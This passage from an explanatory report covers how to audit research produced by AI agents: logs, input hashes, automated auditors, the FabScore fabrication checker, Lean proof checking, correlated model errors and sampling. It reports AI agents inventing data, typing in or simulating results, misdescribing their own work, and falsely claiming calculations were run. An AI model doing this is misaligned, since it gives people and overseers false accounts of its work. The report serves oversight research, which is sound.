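| Original | The laboratory keeps the first record or a true copy | Harder if the agent created the data file itself |
| Accurate | The entry matches what happened | Easier for commands and outputs, harder for the agent's descriptions of them |

The greatest gain is that a checker can rerun the analysis. A GLP inspector can recalculate an average but can't repeat a two-year feeding study. If the whole study is computation, a checker can repeat it, given the data, the code, the version of every software package and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Repeating it means rerunning the agent's code rather than giving the agent the same question again, because the agent might choose a different method.

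The origin of the data is harder to establish. The records of an animal study lead back to a balance or a tissue slide, but those of an agent's study may lead back only to a file that the agent wrote. This happened when Agent Laboratory invented a dataset and did not disclose it. A laboratory can guard against this by recording a hash of each input file before the agent starts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the analysis used a file with a different hash, the agent changed or replaced the data.

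The agent's descriptions of its own work also need checking. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of language models' answers for claims that a computer had run a calculation. Two experts confirmed that ten of these claims were false. The search looked for particular wordings, so it could have missed other false claims, and it does not show how often they occur. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a single session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 model presented accurate tables from a study's result files but misdescribed the study's design, an error that checking only the numbers would not have revealed. Logs of an agent's actions are also firmer evidence than its account of its reasoning, which is more generated text and may omit what determined the choice.

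The log should meet the standard of Part 11, which means the software around the model writes it and the agent has no permission to edit it. It should also include the runs the agent abandoned. A complete log can be far too long for a person to read, so laboratories will probably want another model to read it.

### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues tested how much logs and code help a reader find flaws in research by AI agents. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, projects produced by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 and asked whether each contained a particular flaw. The four flaws were a poor choice of datasets, use of the test data, misuse of accuracy measures and selection of results by test score. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half with it and half without. The model saw only the finished paper in one condition and also saw the logs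 and code in the other.

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, close to chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time. The gain was largest for use of the test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. The auditor can see in the code whether a program trained on the test set, but with only the paper it has to rely on the agent's account. The gain was smallest for the choice of datasets (57.5% to 72.5%). Even with all the records, the auditor wrongly flagged 42% of the projects whose datasets were acceptable, perhaps because the suitability of a dataset is a matter of judgement.

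Overall, the auditor with full records caught 78.3% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. False alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most studies are presumably sound. If a group of agents completes 900 studies a day and 5% have a serious flaw, an auditor with these rates would flag about 35 of the 45 flawed studies and about 257 of the 855 sound ones. Only 12% of its warnings would be correct. Someone would still have to check nearly 300 flagged studies a day, although that is about a third of the total.

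The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditor knew which flaw to look for and had instructions for detecting it. Some flaws were also rare or absent in the agents' own projects, so the researchers planted them in the code and altered the logs to match. A real agent might leave less evidence. But developers have released much stronger models since 2025, and these may raise fewer false alarms. In the published comparison, the auditor received the logs and code together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

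### Checking a paper claim by claim

An auditor that only reads the code can miss a program that looks correct but produces different numbers from the paper's when it runs. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe a tool that also runs the code. A coding agent first extracts every number from the paper's tables and results section, along with the label of each figure, and treats each as a separate claim. It then checks the paper, code and stored logs for contradictions. If reading doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment. It then gives each claim one of six verdicts. The researchers applied FabScore to 144 AI-generated papers that came with code, which yielded 6,978 claims.

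| Verdict | When FabScore gives it | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a rerun support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from the one the code produced | 3.0% |
| No code files | No relevant code exists | 28.8%, together with the next row |
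| Insufficient evidence | Some code exists, but not enough to decide | See above |

The overall fabrication rate was 21.2%. FabScore labels a claim with several faults by the earliest one, so a wrong dataset takes precedence over a wrong number.

"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these cases, because the definition covers any mismatch, including honest bugs. Incorrect formulas or measures accounted for 24.0% of the experiment fabrications. The word fits the largest group (44.6%) better, because the code replaced part of the experiment with simulated or typed-in values. One conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its program generated that figure by adding random noise to 0.85.

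Most result fabrications would have been easy to catch, because 85.9% of them contradicted logs the agent had stored with the paper. In one case, the paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but the results file recorded 2.2. But these cases make up only about 12% of all the fabrications. A laboratory that only compared reports with logs could have missed most of the rest.

Fabrication rates varied greatly between sources. FARS, a 2026 system, had fabrications in 10.0% of its papers and 0.4% of its claims. At Agents4Science, the conference for AI-led research, 81.5% of the rejected papers in the sample and 59.3% of the accepted ones contained at least one fabrication. The accepted papers may look better partly because FabScore could not determine whether 68.5% of their claims were fabricated. A journal that punished fabricated claims but not unverifiable ones would give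 authors a reason to leave out their code.

Six AI researchers checked the suspected fabrications that FabScore found in 30 papers. Two reviewers judged each one and then agreed on a verdict. When FabScore ran on Claude Code, they confirmed 142 of its 144 detections (98.6%) and agreed with its label for the type of fabrication in 83.8% of the confirmed cases. The reviewers could see FabScore's explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

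These figures show that the claims FabScore flags as fabricated usually are, but not how many fabrications it misses. Chen and colleagues did not measure its catch rate, because finding every fabrication by hand would have taken too much work. When they ran the tool with Codex instead of Claude Code, it wrongly flagged more claims, but the experts confirmed 270 fabrications in the same 30 papers. If both versions split the papers into similar claims, the Claude Code version found at most 53% of the fabrications (142 of at least 270). The 21.2% figure also comes from the Claude Code version, so the true fabrication rate may be considerably higher.

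Reviewers who rely on the paper do much worse. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims that FabScore found in the conference's papers. Most of the reviews that raised these concerns had noticed a contradiction within the paper, and very few had compared the paper with the code.

### Four checks and the errors that pass them

Suppose an agent reports that its program can detect liver damage in rats from blood tests with 91% accuracy. A reviewer could compare the report with the log, read the code, rerun the code, or test the program on new data. Each of these checks generally takes more effort than the one before it.

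Looking for the 91% in the log catches a number that the agent misreported or never calculated, but it misses one that somebody typed into the program's code, because the log will correctly show that the program printed 91%.

Reading the code would expose the typed-in figure, as well as an agent that had swapped the planned method for a simpler one. But even code that matches the description in every detail may not have produced the number. The 91% may have come from an earlier version of the program, or from one lucky random starting point.

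Rerunning the program exposes an outdated number, but the reviewer has to use several different random seeds to expose a lucky one, since the original seed would reproduce the same lucky result. A rerun also repeats any error in the data. If the laboratory recorded the damaged rats' results in micrograms and the healthy rats' results in milligrams, the program could reach 91% with every seed by using the difference in units.

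Fresh data from a laboratory that uses one unit throughout would reveal an error caused by mixed units, but not an error that both laboratories make. If both draw blood from healthy rats in the morning and treated rats in the afternoon, the program may be detecting the time of day rather than the effect of the treatment. A second small study can also miss what the first one missed. If a 50-rat study has a 36% chance of missing a rare tumour, another study of that size has the same chance.

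FabScore checks existing records and reruns analyses, but it collects no new data, so a claim it marks as verified can still be false. The graders rejected the two agent-written NeurIPS papers for weak evidence, not for misreporting, so those papers would probably have done well on the same checks.

Computational researchers may be able to download fresh data, but collecting fresh data for a feeding study takes more rats and another two years. A laboratory could also have a different model redo the study from scratch, although the two models might make the same errors.

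### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can check the argument itself. Mathematicians needed this before AI wrote proofs. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on the proof and could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. To check a proof this way, a mathematician writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Many mathematicians now use a proof assistant called Lean.

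On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof could be flawed.

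OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs and corrected claims among the changes. Human referees can easily overlook a sign error, but Lean is well suited to catching one because the step after the error no longer follows from the one before.

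Once Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from its axioms, barring a fault in Lean itself. A reader should confirm that the author added no axioms and did not use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The check works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof, however polished the manuscript is, and a computer can repeat it for hundreds of proofs without losing accuracy. A formal proof also gives people stronger grounds for taking responsibility for a result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results in 249 pages, each with a formal proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, although the model had generated the arguments.

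A formal proof also holds regardless of how many other attempts failed. In an experimental field, by contrast, thousands of unreported failures would make the reported successes less credible, because some could be luck. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. Those failures would not affect the validity of its proofs, but they would help outsiders judge the model.

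Lean does not check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended. A theorem can say anything about every whole number that is both below 3 and above 5 and still be true, because no such numbers exist. In a research paper, conflicting conditions like these could be spread over several pages of definitions. Lean's standard library also defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula that a mathematician would call meaningless can be true in Lean.

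The formal proof may also differ from the one in the manuscript. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean version of an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written argument. An AI system translating a proof into Lean may change the argument because it succeeds when Lean accepts the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the Lean code is correct, the theorem is true, but Lean has not verified the written argument.

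Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve for every program. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but neither the proof nor their examples of failure show how often translations of real papers fail.

Formal proofs also don't show whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven of interest and only one that Lean had verified. Lean also cannot verify observations, such as whether anyone weighed the rats in a study, though it can prove that an average follows from a list of their weights.

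Mathematicians could reduce the translation problem by writing the formal theorem, with all its definitions, before the model starts on the proof. The model could then change its proof without changing the theorem it was asked to prove. People would still have to write or review the formal statements. If a specialist needed two hours for each of OpenAI's 372 families, this would take about 19 weeks of full-time work.

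## Adding a second reviewer or a replication when errors are shared

A specialist reviewing a formal theorem can overlook a bad definition, so the usual safeguard is a second specialist. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). Second signatures, replications and panels of referees all rely on this independence. They protect less when the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first, as one would expect of two copies of one language model.

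### Five levels of dependence

THERP, the method for predicting operator errors, has formulas for this problem. Swain and Guttmann thought it very unusual for one person to check another's work completely independently, so they defined five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas from the handbook. Applied to reviewers, each formula gives the probability that the second reviewer misses an error that the first has missed. Here k is the second reviewer's miss rate when working independently, and the last two columns assume that each reviewer has a miss rate of 10%.

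| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer also misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, the second reviewer in effect copies the first one's verdict half the time and works independently the other half. The second reviewer's skill then makes little difference. Replacing a second reviewer who misses 10% of errors with one who misses 1% lowers the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 5.05%. Keeping the original reviewer but reducing the dependence from high to low lowers it to 1.45%.

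The exact figures are poorly supported. Yang and Park point out that the handbook documented no basis for the weights in the formulas (5%, 14.3% and 50%) and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights, using errors that students made while starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of steps ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from 12 to 16 trials, and both steps failed in only one or two of them.

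A laboratory can estimate the weight for its own reviewers the same way. Suppose the first reviewer missed 40 known errors and the second, who normally misses 10% of errors, missed 22 of those 40. If their misses were independent, the second reviewer would be expected to miss only four. The weight is (22 − 4)/(40 − 4), or 50%, a high degree of dependence.

Swain and Guttmann also explain what makes two checks dependent, using the example of a man who prepares his own tax return. Dependence is high if he checks a column of figures by adding it from the top again, and low if he adds it from the bottom, though he may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day, he will have forgotten the sums, and the second calculation is practically independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably misread it the same way both times, however long he waits. And if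 he gives an accountant a false but believable list of expenses, the accountant's work depends completely on his. An agent that replicates a study from the original data file depends on that file in the same way.

### Why a thousand copies can be worth three

Replications often produce estimates, such as the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, and a laboratory may average them. Averaging n independent estimates divides their variance, a measure of random scatter, by n. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation r (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), averaging divides the variance only by the effective sample size:

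effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between the copies' errors is 0.3, a laboratory that runs 1,000 copies of an agent gets as much information as it would from about 3.3 independent agents (1,000/300.7). The first ten copies are already equivalent to 2.7 independent agents, so the other 990 add only about 0.6. The effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, however many copies the laboratory runs.

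The two sets of formulas are related because THERP's weight equals the correlation between two reviewers' misses when both have the same overall miss rate. High dependence is therefore a correlation of 0.5, at which the average of an unlimited number of estimates would be only as precise as the average of two independent ones.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the automated auditor that had the logs and code caught 78.3% of flawed projects and flagged 30.0% of sound ones. If a laboratory used two such auditors and investigated every project that either one flagged, it would catch 95% of flawed projects and investigate 51% of sound ones, provided the auditors were independent. If their misses and their false alarms were both highly dependent, it would catch 87% and investigate 40.5%. The second auditor would then add too many false alarms for the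 flaws it catches, because it would catch about nine more of every 100 flawed projects but flag ten or eleven more of every 100 sound ones, and most projects are presumably sound.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers argued in the 1980s about the same assumption, that errors are independent. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and identifies the cost of writing everything several times as a major obstacle. Calculations of the method's reliability assumed that the separately written programs would fail independently.

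In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, whose ambiguities had been removed through earlier use, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

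Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees as well. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

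Knight and Leveson offer two main explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or compilers and tests may catch the faults specific to one program but miss the misconceptions that many programmers share. The second explanation would also apply to research agents. If developers and laboratories remove the errors that are easy to find, the agents make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of the remaining errors may be shared.

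Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers answered that some critics had described their work inaccurately. They had tested one small program and concluded that such systems may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that the method never works. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared faults. Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and according to Shape of Code, people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again.

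### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten choices per question, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

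These figures measure how often comparing two models' answers would fail to reveal an error when both are wrong. They do not measure how often both are wrong. If two agents are both wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a 60% rate means that they give the same wrong answer on 30 of the 50, so comparing their answers would give no warning on those 30. If they chose wrong answers at random, they would match on about 17.

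When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate models. A regression on the HELM data estimated this agreement at about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points on HELM and almost 7 on the other leaderboard. Models with different brand names may also be the same model. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

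Shared errors also distort grading. When one model judged others using its own answers as the key, it gave less accurate models inflated scores, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it scored more accurate models too low. The study includes only models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show whether the newest models share more errors, as they would if errors continued to become more alike with rising accuracy.

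Agents more often have to judge uncertain evidence than pick from a list, and forecasting questions test that judgment more directly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question is its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, the three models together would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

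Some answers had probably leaked into the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were nearly certain and correct. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78, so obvious leaks do not explain the result. The filter would miss an answer that was in only one model's training data, but such leaks would tend to make the models' errors less alike.

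A bigger problem is that the correlation counts bad luck as error. Suppose two forecasters both correctly say a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Heads makes both forecasts 50 points too low and tails makes both 50 points too high, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither made a mistake. The 0.77 therefore overstates how many faults the models share. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. The average of their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high.

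### Whether agreement is excessive

The size of the correlation also depends on the baseline used for independence. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg was an author of both papers. They argue that the usual comparison overlooks that some questions are harder than others.

Suppose two models each get 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones wrong, and the test has equal numbers of both. If their errors are independent within each group, both models will be wrong on 6.25% of questions. An analyst who ignored difficulty would expect only 4%, because each model's overall error rate is 20%. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement in the leaderboard data shrank, and some became slightly negative.

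This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The researchers had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own answers, so a misconception shared by all the models would make the affected question look hard. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, their errors seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement.

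A laboratory can estimate how often two reviewers will miss the same error without knowing why they do. The models in the example are both wrong on 6.25% of questions whatever the reason, and Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If models share errors because they were trained similarly, a differently trained model may help. If the question is hard for every model, the laboratory will need a different method or more evidence.

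### When repetition helps

Running the same agent again helps with errors that change from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of error in models that were at the frontier in summer 2025. Work from Anthropic's fellows programme, it divides a model's error into a systematic part, which recurs whenever the model repeats the task, and an incoherent part, which varies:

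error = bias² + variance

Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. On multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Combining several answers reduced the error from variance, as theory predicts.

If runs vary independently, averaging them shrinks only the incoherent part of the error. When 80% of the error is incoherent, averaging five runs leaves 20% + 80%/5, or 36%, of the original error. When only 20% is incoherent, five runs leave 84%, and no number of runs can bring it below 80%. The systematic share plays the same role as r in the formula for effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand runs leave about 30% of the error, almost all of it systematic.

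These results suggest that repetition should help most with long tasks. But they come from tasks with a well-defined target, and open-ended research may be different. Both Claude agents in the NeurIPS experiment stopped exploring too early, though they were working on unrelated questions, which looks more like a shared habit than random variation. Two research papers are also hard to average, and Hägele and colleagues note that combining runs may be impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible.

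Shared errors can also come from the data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold study this mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) for programs that learn to sort cases into two classes. Running a program again on the same data can help if it failed because of its own random choices. But if the data contain no examples of a rare group, every run is likely to fail on that group, and only new data will fix the problem.

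The 50-rat study has a 36% chance of missing a rare tumour. If none of the rats has the tumour, ten agents that analyse the same data will all find nothing, so the chance of missing it remains 36%. A second study with 50 new rats lowers it to about 13% (0.36 × 0.36).

Repeating a run can also reveal errors. If two runs give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both could be right or both could have made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. A laboratory could likewise stop a study and call in a person when two runs give incompatible answers.

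Some systematic errors become random if the laboratory varies the setup. For example, shuffling a list of datasets before each run would stop Agent Laboratory from testing the same first four every time. Shuffling the instructions could also help when their order affects which accuracy measure an agent reports.

### Choosing a second check

The best second check depends on which shared error a laboratory is most worried about.

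| Second check | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | None, only slips that vary between runs | Everything the model does consistently |
| Another model family | Habits specific to one developer's training | Common misconceptions, hard questions, bad data |
| Another method | Faults of one algorithm or statistical assumption | Bad data, or a misunderstanding of the question |
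| Another dataset | Recording errors and chance features of one sample | Flaws in how both laboratories collect data |
| A human | Errors that models share and a suitable expert would notice | Misconceptions that models learned from people |

Switching to another model family usually takes the least effort of any change beyond a simple rerun. Kim and colleagues' results suggest choosing a model with a different developer and a different base architecture, then measuring how often the two models make the same mistakes on problems with known answers. Switching won't remove every shared habit. In the NeurIPS experiment, both GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude agents relied on experiments that were too small.

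A change of method can remove an error even if the same model does the work. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by calculating the area of the triangle they form, which is zero only if they do. This avoids the 180-degree case that a test based on angles can miss. The laboratory has to specify the second method, because two agents free to choose may well pick the same one. A different method doesn't help if both analyses misread micrograms as milligrams.

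New data can reveal a unit error of that kind if the second laboratory labels its columns clearly. The two laboratories also need to differ in whatever might have caused the error. If they buy rats from the same supplier or use the same faulty assay, a second dataset may reproduce the first result because of the same error. A whole body of studies can also share an assumption, so a large number of datasets doesn't guarantee variety.

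A human reviewer brings knowledge that didn't come from a model's training, but may still share its blind spots, because models learn from what people write. Spiro compared the models' errors with those of human forecasters in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, human overestimates and underestimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the models', although five areas are too few to be sure of the pattern. The human forecasters were still much more accurate overall. Swain and Guttmann advise that dependence rises with similar training and responsibilities, which suggests choosing a reviewer from outside the team that wrote the agent's instructions. The reviewer should also reach a verdict before reading the agent's, since someone who starts from the agent's conclusion is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

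## Auditing a sample when output is very large

An independent reviewer may need hours for each study, so a laboratory whose agents complete 900 studies a day can properly review only a few of them. It has to decide which studies to audit and what the audits show about the rest. Laboratories have always had to sample, because no inspector can watch every weighing, but their rules are designed for cases where people can check a meaningful share of the work.

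### How inspectors choose what to look at

The GLP rule, as FindLaw reprints it, requires the quality assurance unit to inspect every study "at intervals adequate to assure the integrity of the study". The unit inspects a phase, such as dosing, rather than watching the whole study, and records any problems, what to do about them and when it will inspect again.

OECD (2022) advises quality assurance inspectors to concentrate on critical phases, the steps a study's validity depends on. They should inspect these steps in every study, along with anything new or rarely done. If a laboratory repeats a routine step very often, inspectors may watch it periodically instead, provided that what they see is typical. Some national authorities don't accept this and want an inspector to see part of the experimental work in every study. Inspectors must still inspect every final report, but they may check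 just a sample of the raw data if there is a lot of it.

Clinical trials use a similar approach. In its E6(R3) guideline, ICH asks the organisation running a trial to judge each risk by how likely it is, how easily someone would detect it, and how it would affect participants and results. Analysts check the combined data from all the hospitals for missing values, outliers or an unexpected lack of variability, which helps them choose which hospitals to visit. They can check a sample of the records and enlarge the sample if the data look poor.

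Some of this suits research agents well. Copies of one model work in much the same way, so a periodic inspection of the process can cover many studies, and a program can compare the logs of all 900 to find unusual ones. Inspecting every final report is much harder, since 900 reports a day at one hour each would require about 113 inspectors. A new model version is also a new technique, so by OECD's logic inspectors should go back to checking every study whenever the developer replaces the model.

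### How many audits it takes

Suppose a share p of all studies contains a certain error, and an auditor examines n studies picked at random. The chance of finding at least one study with the error is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10% of studies have the error, it takes at least 29 audits to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the auditor doesn't always recognise the error, the chance that a single audit finds it is the share of studies with the error multiplied by the recognition rate. An error in 10% of studies that the auditor recognises one time in five is therefore as hard to find as an error in 2% of studies that the auditor always recognises.

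| Share of studies with the error | Audits needed if the auditor always recognises it | Audits needed if the auditor recognises it one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 150,000 |

At four hours per audit, 29 audits take one person about three weeks, and 30,000 take about 60 years. Sampling is therefore practical for common errors but not for rare ones.

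Veterinary scientists use the same mathematics to judge whether a region is free of a disease, and the formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* allow for tests that miss some cases. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* shows that finding no cases can be weak evidence that a disease is absent. Across 20 European countries, about 0.65 of every 1,000 tests found atypical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. At that rate, a country that ran 1,933 tests would have a 30% chance of finding no cases even if its surveillance missed none, and a 53% chance if it missed half.

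If an audit of n studies finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (the rule of three). This applies only to errors that the auditor would have recognised. However, finding one bad study among 29 doesn't show that 10% are bad. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about disease surveys, where one positive test does not show that a disease is more common than the threshold the survey was designed to detect.

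The one-in-five figure also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching the error. If one auditor in five always recognises it and the other four never do, 149 audits by the same person have only a 20% chance of finding it. The laboratory should therefore divide the sample among several auditors with different backgrounds. It can plant known errors to estimate how often they recognise one.

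### What depends on total output

The number of audits needed to detect an error hardly depends on the number of studies, unless there are few. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* calculated that a survey for African swine fever on an island with 5,000 pigs needed 29 random samples to detect the disease if 10% were infected. An island with five million pigs would need about the same number. With only 50 studies, five of them bad, 22 audits are enough.

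This helps a laboratory that wants to know whether its agents make a common error, but it doesn't help the people who use the individual studies. If 1% of 10,000 studies are defective, 300 audits will find about three defective studies and leave about 97 undetected. With 100,000 studies and the same error rate, 300 audits will still find about three but leave about 997 undetected.

The sample also has to be random, and the agents must not be able to tell which studies will be audited. The results apply only to the period and model version the sample came from.

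### When shared errors help the auditor

An audit can be more useful when agents share errors, even though shared errors make a second opinion from the same model less useful. If an auditor finds that an agent read blank cells as zeros, and the laboratory has kept the data and code for every study, a program can search all of them for the same fault. Auditors can rarely do this with a human technician's slip.

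The gain depends on how many separate faults there are among the defective studies. The table assumes that 100 of 10,000 studies are defective and that 300 studies are audited at random. It also assumes that auditors recognise every fault they encounter and that a search then finds every other study with the same fault.

| Separate faults behind the 100 bad studies | Bad studies found on average, including by search |
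|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 10, each affecting 10 studies | 26 |
| 100, each affecting one study | 3 |

Regulated laboratories already do something similar. The OECD wants inspectors who find a significant problem in a shared process to tell the directors of all studies that use it. ICH calls for a root cause analysis after serious noncompliance in a trial.

Some faults are much easier to search for than others. A program can find blanks that became zeros, but it can't easily find every study in which an agent gave up on a promising method too soon. If no auditor recognises a fault, it stays in every study that has it, however common it is.

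### What happens to review when output doubles

At software companies, AI has already increased output faster than the number of reviewers has grown. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The technology chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review.

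The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI probably doesn't account for all of that increase, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

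| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each person's capacity for careful review stayed about the same, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments.

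The drop in human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. After controlling for author and month, changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely than others to get a human review. He et al. caution that these measures miss many defects. Reducing review may be riskier in research than in software, because bad code often breaks something people notice, whereas a wrong conclusion can go unnoticed for years.

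The company was unusually favourable to AI, but similar signs appear elsewhere. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests people had written with AI received no outside review or comment. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate was far lower for automated accounts.

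Academic reviewers face the same pressure as submissions to conferences such as AAAI and journals such as *Organization Science* grow. A conference can recruit more reviewers, but less experienced ones may recognise fewer errors. By the sampling formula, doubling the number of audits while halving the recognition rate leaves the chance of finding an error almost unchanged.

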